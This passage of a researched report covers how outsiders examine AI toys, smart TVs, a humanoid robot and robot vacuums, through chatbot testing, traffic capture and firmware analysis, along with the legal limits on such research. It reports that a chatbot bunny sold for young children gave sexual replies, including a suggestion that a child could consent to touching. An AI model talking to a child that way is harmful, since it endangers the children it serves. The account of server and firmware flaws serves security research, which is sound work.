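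The 2026 survey also found problems that had little to do with conversation. Daily Voice reports that Ropet, a robotic pet from a Chinese company, unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in its "Minor Mode", which the company claims prevents new photographs. As with Miko's time limit, one failure was enough to disprove the claim. The researchers would have learned much less from seeing no photographs, because the camera might have worked at some other time.

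### A rabbit returns after 48 hours

In a narrower test in the autumn of 2026, the British campaign group Alliance 4 Children bought a plush bunny sold as Luocute on Amazon and eBay, and an adult spoke to it as a young child would. Mortimer reported that the bunny gave sexual replies, including a suggestion that a child could consent to sexual touching. The listing advertised conversation in 66 languages and a voice-cloning option that would let the toy speak in a parent's voice. The seller offered the bunny for children aged three and up, although it could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

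This test covered one toy and one set of questions, but that was enough for the decision at hand. A seller of a product for three-year-olds cannot defend that answer as a rare event. Amazon removed the listing after *Byline Times* asked about it, and the government said it was "urgently investigating".

The bunny was back on Amazon under a different seller about 48 hours later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Amazon then removed that listing too. A marketplace listing belongs to a seller, so removing it does not stop another seller from offering the same product. Someone must recognise the product again, and cheap toys are often sold under several names.

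A letter signed by 52 members of both houses of Parliament went to Downing Street on 20 November. It asked the Business Secretary to use his existing powers to stop sales of chatbot toys to children until somebody had shown them to be safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Amazon acted only after Alliance 4 Children had found a bad answer, whereas the letter's proposal would put the burden of proof on sellers, who would have to produce evidence of safety first. The calculation above gives some idea of how much evidence that might take.

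### The open console behind Bondu's toy

Common Sense Media published its assessment of the three toys, including Bondu's, in January 2026. That month, Thacker and a fellow researcher found that Bondu's staff console was open to outsiders.

Common Sense Media's researchers had talked to the toys, read the privacy policies and tried the parental controls, but none of this could have led them to the console. The fault was in a login page on Bondu's server and did not affect how the toy behaved, so families were equally exposed whether or not their toy had ever given a bad answer. Taking the toy apart would not have revealed the fault, and neither would recording its network traffic, which would have shown speech travelling to the company's server as intended.

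Thacker found the fault by trying to log in. Outsiders try this less often than they talk to toys, partly because testing a company's server without permission can be a crime in many countries, whereas buyers can do more or less what they like with their own toys. Independent testers therefore have the least freedom to examine the part of the product that holds the most sensitive data.

### Senators, retailers and two state laws

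Legislators can ask companies about what testers cannot examine, but a senator's letter does not compel a reply. If Curio answered Senator Blackburn's office about its privacy policy, the answer does not seem to be public. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter urging the FTC to investigate whether AI toy companies were engaging in unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC can demand documents, and in September 2025 it had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers, though that inquiry concerned chatbots in general.

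On 23 November 2026 more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys likely to be used by under-16s. By 2 December Amazon was removing most of them. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the removals covered Miko, Curio, Alilo, Ropet, Contixo and several other brands, and that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

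Amazon's removals did not closely follow the test results. It removed Miko 3, which had improved since 2025, along with Alilo's bunny, which had failed twice. Miko pointed out that the 2026 survey had found its safeguards the most consistent. Brinsa reports in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* that Amazon's public statement mentions neither warnings nor refunds for families who already own either toy, and that eBay has since announced a worldwide ban.

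In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16. It will apply to all sellers in the state, and Giella reports that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar five-year moratorium on 24 November. It covers toys intended for children 12 and younger and begins on 22 February 2027.

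Under both laws, an inspector needs to establish whether a toy contains a chatbot of the kind the law covers and what age the toy is for, but does not have to measure how often it gives bad answers. This is closer to the question that the German regulator asked about Cayla. Age may be the most disputed point. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found many listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18. The chatbot could also be hard to check for, because it runs on a server. A company could sell a toy with scripted lines and connect it to a language model later, and an inspector who had examined it in the shop would have found only the script.

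## Laboratory studies of where household devices send data

Talking to a toy does not show a tester where it sends the recording, so researchers connect the device to a network they control and keep a copy of everything it sends and receives.

The researchers use an ordinary computer as the Wi-Fi access point, so all traffic between the device and the internet passes through it, and a program saves that traffic to a file. They also log each action they take, such as ringing a doorbell, and when they took it.

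Encryption hides the contents of a device's messages but not their destination, timing or size. Every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, must have a readable destination address so that the network can deliver it. Devices also usually look up a server by name before contacting it, and the name often identifies a company. The file also records the time and size of each packet, and comparing these with the log can link a burst of data to an action in the room. A camera that sends two megabytes whenever somebody walks past, and almost nothing otherwise, is very probably sending pictures. Bouvet's testers applied the same reasoning to Hello Barbie's recordings.

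### Eighty-one devices in Boston and London

*Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (Ren, Dubois and colleagues, 2019), a study from Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London, set the pattern for this work. The researchers bought 46 devices in American shops and 35 in British ones, including cameras, smart speakers, televisions, lights and kitchen appliances. Twenty-six models were common to both countries. The team ran 34,586 controlled experiments, most of them automated so that each action could be repeated at least 30 times. They also recorded the devices' network traffic for 112 hours while nobody was using them. For six months, 36 participants used the Boston laboratory, which looked like a studio apartment, as they pleased.

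Unlike Bouvet, the researchers did not try to decrypt any traffic. In early trials, attempts to decrypt it usually failed and often made devices malfunction, which would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure.

"Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices" found that 72 of the 81 devices contacted at least one company other than the manufacturer, but this count includes firms that rent out servers. The American devices contacted 98 such supporting destinations and only seven belonging to other outside parties, such as advertising and analytics companies. Some contacts were still hard to justify. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, although nobody had set up a Netflix account on any of them.

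In the Boston laboratory, 56 percent of devices contacted a server outside their region, as did 83.8 percent in the London laboratory. Most of the traffic from both laboratories went to the United States. Among the other overseas countries, China received the most, largely because Chinese makers rent servers from Alibaba. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) reports that 99.75 percent of the traffic from 77 devices in China stayed in the country, much of it on servers run by Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent. Makers may well use other servers for the models they export.

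All 81 devices sent something without encryption, though rarely anything personal. An exception was a Xiaomi camera that sent its hardware identifier, with the date and time, whenever it detected movement. Deciding what counted as encrypted was itself difficult, because standard software could not classify nearly half of the traffic. For the remainder, Ren and colleagues measured how random the bytes looked. The usual measure, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

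$$H = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of bytes that have the value $b$. Encrypted web traffic averaged 0.85 and ordinary text 0.25, so the researchers treated anything above 0.8 as probably encrypted and anything below 0.4 as probably not. Unencrypted video scored 0.87, however, because compression also makes data look random. On this measure alone, a secure video stream looks the same as one that a stranger on the network could watch, so the researchers had to pick out video by its traffic pattern instead.

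They also trained a program to recognise what a user had done from the sizes of packets and the gaps between them. They scored it on recordings it had not seen, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of its identifications that were right and $R$ is the share of real events that it found. For 30 of the 81 devices the score was above 0.75, which the researchers took as reliable. An internet provider could use the same technique to work out when a family is at home.

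The program also helped find things that devices did unprompted. In 28 hours with no one in the Boston laboratory, a Zmodo video doorbell produced 1,845 bursts of data that matched its response to movement, more than one a minute. The researchers could not find the cause, which might have been interference from other equipment, deliberate recording or a mistake by the program.

Manual testing gave firmer evidence about the same doorbell. The doorbell uploaded pictures when first switched on and whenever somebody moved in front of it. The maker had not documented this, and the researchers found no way to stop the pictures or see them. A Ring doorbell recorded video of everyone who passed, and its maker disclosed this only in the privacy policy.

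These results describe devices as they were in 2018 and 2019. A survey of the field, *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), warns that researchers need to check how well such measurements remain valid over time. One way to keep measurements current is to collect data from device owners. *IoT Inspector* (2019) describes a free program that 4,322 people installed at home, which gathered traffic from 44,956 devices. This gave the researchers a wider variety of devices than a laboratory study, but no record of what each family was doing when a device sent data. They still found that smart televisions contacted about 350 advertising and tracking domains.

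### Televisions that recognise the picture

Many smart televisions use automatic content recognition to identify what their owners watch. The television captures the picture or sound at short intervals, reduces it to a fingerprint and sends that to a server, which looks for a match in a library of known programmes and advertisements. The maker can then sort viewers into groups for advertisers. In 2017 the FTC sued the American manufacturer Vizio for tracking viewing in this way without viewers' consent.

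Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, tested Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. They recorded an hour of traffic for each way of using the television, and repeated the tests with the user logged in or out and with tracking allowed or refused. They identified the relevant traffic without decrypting it, by looking for server names containing "acr", short for automatic content recognition, and checking that traffic to those servers stopped when they refused tracking.

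The table gives one hour of traffic between the British sets and the recognition servers, with tracking allowed. The Samsung column covers only the server that Anselmi and colleagues believed received the fingerprints.

| Use of the television | LG (kilobytes) | Samsung (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Home page, nobody watching | 265 | none recorded |
| Broadcast channel through an aerial | 4,760 | 441 |
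| Maker's own free internet channels | 263 | 9 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 9 |
| Laptop or games console plugged in | 4,297 | 205 |
| Picture sent from a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi | 266 | 30 |

Recognition traffic rose sharply when someone used the television as a plain screen for a laptop or console. Owners who avoid a set's own apps to protect their privacy would probably not expect this. Streaming apps produced little of this traffic, and the researchers suspected that agreements with content companies were the reason. In the United States, but not in Britain, the makers' own free channels also produced heavy recognition traffic.

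LG's documents describe a capture every 10 milliseconds, but the television sent data every 15 seconds, so it evidently collected fingerprints and sent them in batches. The Samsung television sent its batches about once a minute.

To refuse tracking, the researchers changed eleven settings on the LG set and six on the Samsung, after which all traffic to the recognition servers stopped in both countries. This result favours the two makers, but the search relied on server names, so it would have missed fingerprints sent to a server with an unrelated name.

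### A humanoid robot's five-minute reports

The G1 is a walking humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. It has cameras, microphones and a laser scanner, and its base price of about 13,500 dollars is low for a humanoid. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales went to universities, research institutions and individual developers.

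Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the data that one G1 robot sent to remote servers. They recorded the messages inside the robot before they were encrypted, so they could read the contents. Over ten minutes on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each report gave the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, which software services were running, and processor and memory use. The robot connected to the two receiving servers within five seconds of starting up.

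The reports contained no sound or pictures, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found audio, video and laser-scan streams running inside the robot, along with software for sending video to the cloud. They argued that these could serve for surveillance, but acknowledged that their limited inspection could not confirm this. Some accounts omitted that qualification. Humanoid Guide, for instance, says the research alleged that the robot regularly transmitted audio and video.

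The volume of traffic also argues against continuous video. In a longer report on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, which would be enough for a modest video stream. But he also gives the total for the ten minutes, 187,378 bytes, and that works out at

$$\frac{187{,}378 \times 8}{600} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ bits per second},$$

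about one four-hundredth of the quoted rate. The higher figure may describe how fast the connection carried a short burst. The smaller one rules out continuous video to that server during the test. It does not rule out sound, since 187 kilobytes would hold about a minute and a half of compressed speech. The periodic reports would account for only about 14 kilobytes of the total.

Unitree responded on 29 September that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only when a customer sets up and authorises the connection, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or in the customer's own country. Unitree said it collected no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

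This is closer to the researchers' evidence than the tone of the dispute suggests. Battery and temperature readings can reasonably be called health status, though joint torques and a list of running services fit the term less well. The main disagreements are about consent and where the data goes. Mayoral-Vilches found no setting for refusing the reports and described a supervising program that restarted the reporting software if someone stopped it. An owner can still block the traffic at the router but will lose some functions. Alias Robotics, the security company that Mayoral-Vilches founded, later examined Unitree's updated firmware and reported in *Insecure Humanoids* that the regular transmissions were still going to servers in China.

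Outsiders could largely determine whether the servers are in China or Singapore. Ren and colleagues found that public databases matching internet addresses to countries are highly inaccurate. Signal travel time is better evidence. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server's reply reaches a probe in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request, the server is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Anselmi and colleagues located the television makers' servers with a tool based partly on such measurements.

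A server's location does not show who reads the data. Unitree's engineers in China could log in to a server in Singapore, and a Chinese legal demand would be addressed to the company wherever its servers were. A server in China might hold battery readings that nobody opens. Establishing who has access would require records from Unitree.

Alias Robotics sells robot security, and both papers promote its security software. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by the Czech research institute CIIRC, notes that public evidence on the G1 rests mainly on these two studies and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. According to Humanoid Guide, no independent audit of the whole robot had resolved the dispute by September 2026.

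### Small messages and quiet devices

Traffic volume is becoming a less reliable way to judge a device as more devices run AI models locally. An hour of speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second is about 7.2 megabytes, which an examiner would probably notice. A device that transcribed the speech itself could send the same hour in about 54 kilobytes, assuming 9,000 words of six characters each. The G1's ten minutes of traffic could have held more than three hours of conversation as text. The reports that the researchers read contained no transcribed speech, but an examiner who could see only sizes and times could not have ruled it out.

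A device can also store data and send it later. A camera might record to its own memory for a month and upload the result in a few minutes, or begin recording only after an update. The 112 idle hours in Boston and London were long for a laboratory test but very short compared with the years a doorbell is in use.

A recording of network traffic made in the home also cannot show where the first server sends the data next, as with Bondu's toy. Even the company using that first server may be hard to identify. If the server is rented, its address may reveal only that Amazon owns the machine.

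### The app on the parent's phone

Ren and colleagues left companion apps out of their analysis because earlier methods had already covered them, but the phone usually holds far more information about a family than the toy does. Cybernews checked ten toy and robot-companion apps, and Amir reported in June 2026 that half of all the permissions the apps declared were ones Android classes as dangerous. Seven of the ten apps contained trackers, which are SDKs that collect user information for analytics or advertising.

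The apps listed in BANG Premier's *Experts issue warning about AI toy apps* include those for Miko, Loona and Eilik, but also for Sphero, Ozobot and a LEGO education kit, so the problem extends to well-known brands. Cybernews called on developers to ask for fewer permissions and on parents to take more control.

An examiner can cheaply check an Android app for permissions and well-known SDKs without owning the toy it controls, because the installation file lists the permissions and contains recognisable SDK code. The check shows only what the app could collect, since some permissions have ordinary uses and a tracker may be inactive. Apitor's app contained JPush's SDK and had permission to read the phone's location, but only evidence of the transmission would show that the location reached JPush's servers.

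*Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* cites 2023 research showing that companion apps and the SDKs inside them could learn about other devices in the home by misusing the messages that devices broadcast to find one another on the network. For example, a toy's app might learn which television and cameras a family owns.

### Language models that read the traffic

Before examining a device, someone has to know it is there and who made it, which can be difficult in a rented flat or an office. Network traffic contains clues, but they often point to the wrong company. A device's hardware address may identify the chip maker Espressif rather than the brand on the box, and the servers it contacts may belong to Tuya, a Chinese smart-home platform that many brands use.

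Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026), in *What's on My Network?*, checked such clues against 245 devices that experts had labelled. No single clue identified the brand for more than a third of the devices that had that clue. The researchers then trained a small language model to combine all the clues, using records that volunteers contributed through the IoT Inspector program. The model named the right company 98.69 percent of the time across 2,015 vendors.

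That figure largely measures agreement between two models, because a larger language model supplied the labels and the researchers checked a sample of them against experts' judgements. Common brands also dominate the figure. When Mahmood and colleagues gave every vendor equal weight, accuracy fell to 90.73 percent. The model does worse on obscure brands, which are the ones buyers know least about.

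*An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (Worae and Mastorakis, 2025) describes Revelation, a system that uses language models to explain what a device is doing. It converts a recording of network traffic into searchable summaries. A user can ask, for example, which servers a device looked up while it was behaving oddly, and the system retrieves the relevant records and writes an answer. Worae and Mastorakis tested it with 160 questions about four recordings. Combining keyword search with search by meaning produced higher-scoring answers than search by meaning alone, but the scores measured how closely the answers resembled reference texts, which only roughly indicates whether they were correct.

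Revelation could make traffic analysis available to owners who cannot read a packet file, but it would not let them see encrypted content. It discards payload data that looks random before passing the recording to the language model, because neither a model nor a person could interpret that data. In most household devices, any speech or pictures would be in the discarded data.

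## Robot vacuums examined by their owners and by researchers

A vacuum owner who cannot read the machine's encrypted traffic can still examine the program that produces it, which is stored inside the machine. Firmware analysis means obtaining a copy of that program and working out what it can do. An examiner takes the copy from an update file or the device's memory, unpacks it, and reads the pieces or runs them on another computer. Some pieces are settings and scripts in plain text, but most are machine code, which specialist software can turn back into something like the original source code, usually without the names and comments its programmers wrote.

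A copy of the firmware, unlike a traffic recording, includes functions that nobody has switched on, like the debugging function in the robot Kaspersky studied. But it cannot show whether anyone has ever used a function, or what happens on the maker's server.

Owners and researchers have examined robot vacuums for years, because the devices map the home and many carry cameras and microphones. In *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, Giese and braelynn describe five years of conference talks on vacuums from Roborock, Dreame, Xiaomi and smaller companies. They then turned to Ecovacs, a manufacturer in Suzhou, China, whose robots they had been studying since 2018.

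### Ecovacs takes two years to close the gaps

Researchers first warned Ecovacs about several vulnerabilities in December 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family*. One was that only the phone app, not the robot or the server, checked the four-digit PIN that protected the robot's live video.

In May 2024, strangers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States within a week. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, drawing on an investigation by ABC News in Australia, reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, opened the app and found somebody using the camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again and a voice shouted racist abuse at his family. A vacuum in Los Angeles chased a dog, and another in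 El Paso shouted slurs until its owners unplugged it.

Giese and Braelynn Luedtke examined eleven Ecovacs products, including lawn mowers and air purifiers, and presented their findings at the Def Con hacking conference that August. Paganini (2024), in *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners*, reports that anyone within 450 feet could take control of a robot over Bluetooth and then reach its camera and microphone through the internet. No light showed that the camera was on. Some models were supposed to play a spoken warning every five minutes, but an intruder could delete the sound file. Recording a robot's network traffic in a home where no one was attacking it would not have revealed any of these problems.

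Ecovacs at first declined to fix the faults, saying they were "extremely rare in typical user environments" and required specialised tools to exploit. It changed its mind within weeks. ABC then tested the claim about tools. With the owner's permission and Giese's help, a reporter who was not a hacker used a smartphone to access the camera and microphone of an X2.

The Bluetooth flaw probably did not cause the May intrusions, because the homes were hundreds of miles apart. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries email addresses and passwords stolen from other services. Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* quotes a company statement describing log-in attempts at 90 times the daily average, all from one internet address, which Ecovacs had blocked. The company said it had found no evidence that the passwords came from its own systems. Credential stuffing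 is plausible, and the weak PIN check would explain why a stolen password was enough to open the video. But credential stuffing does not explain why Swenson's robot moved again after he changed his password, unless the intruder's earlier log-in stayed valid. Giese and Luedtke had found that Ecovacs' servers kept log-in tokens even after a user deleted an account. Only Ecovacs has the server records that could confirm the cause.

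The repairs took longer than the announcements suggested. Ecovacs told ABC in October 2024 that it had resolved the PIN problem. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists a server change dated 17 December 2024 as part of the fix for what appears to be the same fault. CISA warned that its list of affected products was incomplete. It listed no fix for a fault in file permissions, which seems to be the one that let intruders delete the camera warning.

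More findings in 2025 showed that the vacuums' base stations, which empty and recharge them, did not check firmware updates before installing them, so an attacker could have sent a malicious one. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* records that every affected device had a fix by July 2025 and that there were no known attacks. By then the company's attitude to the researchers had changed, and Ecovacs thanked Giese, Luedtke and their colleague Chris Anderson by name in *Base station communication security issues of DEEBOT series products* (2025).

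Ecovacs also collects pictures and sound to train its AI models. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) quotes the company's assurance that the robot anonymises the data before uploading it. Firmware analysis could show whether the robot contains code that removes identifying details, but someone would still have to judge whether a photograph of a living room can be anonymous.

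### A vacuum that stopped when its reports stopped

In 2025 the engineer Harishankar Narayanan described recording the network traffic of his $300 iLife A11 robot vacuum. The vacuum was constantly sending logs and other data to its maker without his consent. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. A few days later the vacuum would not start.

Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that the service centre then switched the machine on, found nothing wrong and returned it. The vacuum worked at home for a few days and failed again. This happened several times, until the centre refused further repairs because the warranty had run out. Narayanan then took the vacuum apart and got into its operating system through a debugging connection that had no password. In the logs he found a command with a timestamp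 matching the moment the vacuum had stopped working. He reversed the command, and the vacuum started.

His evidence is good on the main point. He had a log entry, a matching time and a machine that recovered when he undid the command. The repeated failures also fit his explanation, because the technicians reset the firmware and used a network that blocked nothing. But the evidence comes from one owner examining one machine, and the log does not show who sent the command or why. 80 Level, a website for game developers, suggested that either a person at the company or an automatic script disabled the vacuum. The script is more likely because the vacuum repeatedly worked for a few days and then failed.

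The published accounts contain no reply from iLife, so its motive is unknown. A maker might want to punish an owner who blocks its data collection, or it might stop a robot with a large battery for safety reasons once the robot no longer reports its condition. Neither reason explains why iLife did not tell the owner, or apparently its own service centre.

Narayanan also complained that the vacuum sent a map of his home to the maker. 80 Level notes that iLife had advertised the mapping function, although customers may not have known that the map was sent to the maker. The remote disabling command fits this report's definition of a hidden capability much better than the mapping does. Polskie Radio, Poland's public broadcaster, reports that Narayanan also found a program installed on the vacuum that allowed full remote control.

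A remote command that disables a device can be useful, for instance if a thief has taken it or its battery might catch fire. Any maker that can replace a device's firmware can already disable it, whether or not the firmware contains a special command. The iLife case also shows that owners who block a device's traffic may lose the use of it. A Unitree robot loses some functions when its owner blocks its traffic, whereas Narayanan's vacuum stopped working until he repaired it himself.

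### One owner's log-in and thousands of homes

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI work at a company that manages holiday properties, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The Romo is made by DJI, a Chinese company better known for its drones. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to write his own control app.

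When Azdoufal's app connected, DJI's servers treated him as the owner of other people's vacuums too. He could see live video, switch on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries were affected. TechSpot reports about 6,700 vacuums, or more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations.

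He reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting it. DJI largely confirmed the finding when it said, according to TechRadar, that it was patching the vulnerabilities. A further weakness remained after the first repairs, and The Verge withheld the details to give the company time to fix it.

Examining the Romo's firmware might not have revealed this fault, because the mistake was on the server. The server checked that Azdoufal was a customer but did not check which vacuums were his. Encrypting the video on its way to the server would not have prevented this, because the server was sending the video to the wrong person. As with Bondu's console, an outsider could discover the fault only by connecting to the company's systems.

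The published accounts describe the Romo flaw as a vulnerability, and nothing in them suggests that DJI intended it. But if someone less scrupulous had found it first, its effect on a family would have been much the same as a backdoor's.

### Locked chips and one model at a time

Narayanan could read his vacuum's logs because iLife had protected them badly. Better-protected products are harder to examine. *Multi-LLM Energy Reasoning for Binary-Free Zero-Day IoT Detection* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles: makers encrypt firmware, compress it in proprietary formats, remove the labels that make code readable and add protections against analysis. A maker can also lock the chip to stop anyone copying its memory through the connections used in the factory.

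Such measures often improve security. The Ecovacs advisory *Serial Port and Password Security Vulnerabilities in Deebot X2 OMNI Devices* (November 2025) describes a connection inside the vacuum that the company had not properly closed and an administrator password that was easy to crack. New firmware fixes both, which protects owners from thieves and malicious repairers but probably also makes the next independent examination harder.

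The public record is skewed because researchers publish most about products they can get into, and those tend to be badly secured. A well-secured vacuum could contain the same disabling command as the iLife, and an outsider might never find it. The absence of published findings about a brand is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

Jamshidi and colleagues try to work around locked firmware by using three language models to estimate a device's risk from descriptions of it, such as its settings and the services it runs. In their simulations, small changes to a description raised the estimated risk by 20 to 35 percent. They do not claim to detect actual flaws, and a buyer could not use the method to find out whether a particular vacuum has a disabling command.

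The other obstacle is the amount of work each model requires. CISA's January 2025 notice gives separate corrected firmware versions for more than twenty Ecovacs products, and even closely related models such as the X2 Omni and X2 Combo had different version numbers. An examiner therefore cannot assume that findings from one model hold for another. Giese told TechRadar, in *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you*, that Ecovacs had been "a bit unlucky" in 2024, because he usually moves to a different manufacturer each year. At that rate, a few specialists can cover only a small part of the market.

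Shared parts can reduce the work of examining these devices. Narayanan says the circuit board in his iLife also appears in vacuums sold under the Xiaomi, Wyze, Viomi and Proscenic brands. That gives other researchers a good place to start, but a shared board does not show that those vacuums have the same command, since each brand may run different software and use its own servers.

### How well automatic detectors work

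Programs that search code for flaws could make this work cheaper. Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, tested how well such programs transfer to firmware. They collected code from public firmware projects, and three experts labelled which samples were vulnerable. They then trained language models on different collections of code and tested them all on the same firmware samples, which they had kept out of training.

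Most code is not vulnerable, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right most of the time. Rumman and colleagues therefore scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of vulnerable and safe samples that the detector classified correctly, $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of flaws it missed. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

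| Detector | Score (MCC) |
|---|---|
| Large general-purpose language model, given a few examples | 0.27 |
| Conventional code-checking program | 0.31 |
| Model trained on the best general collection of flaws | 0.44 |
| Model trained on firmware only | 0.58 |
| Model trained on general code, then on firmware | 0.69 |
| Five such models combined | 0.73 |

Training on firmware mattered more than model size. Rumman and colleagues do not name the general-purpose model in the first row, so its low score is weak evidence of how the best models available at the end of 2026 would perform.

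When Rumman and colleagues set the combined detector to raise false alarms on only 0.5 percent of safe samples, it missed 21 percent of the flaws, compared with 71 percent for the conventional program. Suppose that a vacuum's firmware has 20,000 pieces of code, 20 of them vulnerable, and that the detector performs as well on them. It would find about 16 of the flaws and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. An expert would still have to check every alarm, but that is far less work than reading all 20,000 pieces by hand.

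The detectors would probably perform worse on a real vacuum, because they read source code, which makers rarely publish, and an examiner usually has only machine code. Machine code usually lacks the names found in source code, and when Rumman and colleagues replaced those names, the combined detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.63. On actual hardware, 29 of 40 flaws that the combined detector reported proved exploitable.

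These detectors look for programming mistakes, so they are not designed to flag unwelcome functions that work as intended, such as iLife's disabling command. Finding hidden capabilities requires a description of what each part of the firmware does and a person who can compare it with what the buyer was told.

A general-purpose coding assistant may be more useful for that purpose. Lichtenberg argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit software flaws. The Romo case partly supports this, because one man working in his spare time with an assistant reached thousands of machines. But Azdoufal is a software engineer, and nobody has measured how long he would have taken without help. The assistant made DJI's system easier to understand, but it would not have made the vacuum cheaper or unlocked an encrypted chip. Intruders can buy the same help, and they do not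 have to write up what they find.

### Who is allowed to look

In the United States, an owner who gets past a lock on a vacuum's software may break copyright law, even without copying anything for sale. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including firmware. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions.

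One exemption covers good-faith security research. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, and must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The work must be set up to avoid harming the public, and the researcher must use the results mainly to make such devices safer. The exemption first took effect in 2016, and the Librarian has renewed it at every review so far. The current three-year term began on 28 October 2024, so the exemption will lapse in October 2027 unless it is renewed again.

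The exemption lets a researcher bypass a digital lock but does not permit anyone to distribute a tool for doing so. An expert may therefore be able to examine a vacuum lawfully but not to give other owners a tool to repeat the check. The exemption's wording also fits a search for vulnerabilities better than a search for hidden capabilities. Narayanan's attempt to find out why his vacuum had stopped was closer to repair, and separate exemptions cover some repairs. A permanent provision of section 1201 lets people disable undisclosed collection of personal information, but it concerns records of a person's online activities, so it may not cover floor plans.

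None of these rules gives a researcher the right to access a company's servers or another family's vacuum. The main American law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to such access. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Someone in Azdoufal's position could lawfully own his vacuum, mean no harm and still take a legal risk by testing whether the server would let him see someone else's.

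In the European Union, the 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works while using it, and a contract cannot remove that right. Turning machine code back into readable code is more restricted. The directive allows this for making other software work with the program, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also do it to correct errors. Neither exception clearly covers an owner who only wants to know whether a working vacuum contains a command to disable it.

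## A dormant word filter in a phone, and planted behaviour in AI models

Extracting a device's software shows which functions it contains, but examiners can still disagree about what a function is for. In 2021, government laboratories in Lithuania and Germany examined phones from Xiaomi, a Chinese company that had just become Europe's largest smartphone seller. The Lithuanian laboratory warned that the phones had a built-in ability to censor, while the German one found nothing that called for action.

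### What Lithuania found in the phone

Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre (2021), part of the defence ministry, examined one phone model each from Huawei, Xiaomi and OnePlus for its *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania*. Its staff decompiled preinstalled apps into readable code and recorded network traffic.

The combination let them read some data that they could not have read from a traffic recording alone. They reconstructed how Xiaomi's browser encrypted its usage statistics and then decrypted a sample. An SDK in the browser, made by the Chinese analytics company Sensors Data, sent details such as the phone's model, region and browser settings to servers in Singapore. The centre counted 61 kinds of data, although its list includes nine of them twice.

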